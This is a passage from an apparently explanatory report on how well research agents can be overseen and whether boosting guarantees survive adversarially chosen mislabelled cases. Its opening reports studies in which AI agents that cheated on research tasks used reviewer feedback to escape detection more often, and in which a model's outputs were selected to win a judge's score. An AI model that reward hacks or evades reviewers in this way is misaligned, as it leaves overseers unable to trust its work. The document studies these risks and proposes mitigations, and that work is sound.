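Feedback may make the problem worse. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), AI agents that cheated on research tasks saw the reviewers' reasons after each failed attempt. The share that had escaped detection at least once rose from 5 percent after one round to 37 percent after five.

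*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a different result with code. When a model saw a judge's score after each of four revisions, its score fell from 0.68 to 0.57. The paper concludes that, for models of this ability, selecting the outputs that a judge scores highest is a bigger danger than deliberate persuasion.

### Which boosting guarantees apply

The table applies the boosting guarantees to a source that chooses its cases. Its entries are inferences from what each guarantee assumes about wrong labels.

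| Guarantee | Assumption about wrong labels | Does it cover a source that chooses cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Every label has the same chance of being flipped | No, because the source seeks out cases with a higher error rate |
| Bounded noise | Every label is more likely right than wrong | Only if the overseer is usually right on the chosen cases |
| Agnostic setting | None | Only if the source doesn't adapt between cases, and the learner may copy the wrong labels |
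| RMBoost | Any pattern of label errors | It covers deliberately chosen errors, but not deliberately chosen inputs |
| Malicious noise, as in SmoothBoost | A small share of examples may be anything at all | Yes, up to that share |

Malicious noise is the closest match, but SmoothBoost's proof allowed only one malicious case in 6,400 for a linear problem. At that rate, a training set of 104,000 cases could contain only 16, far fewer than the contractor's 4,000. The proof also assumes that the remaining cases are labeled correctly, whereas 5 percent of the ordinary labels in this example are wrong.

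Even when the guarantee holds, a model could get every case of the type the contractor chose wrong and still meet a 5 percent error target, because that type makes up only 0.1 percent of ordinary cases. A developer who uses red-teaming to eliminate rare failures needs a separate test for each type of failure.

A limit on each source's share of the training data would have to apply across all rounds, since a contractor could otherwise add a few more cases in each round. The developer can also send a random sample of each source's cases to a more careful overseer. With 90 percent of the labels wrong, ten cases would almost certainly reveal the problem, provided the second overseer doesn't have the same weakness.
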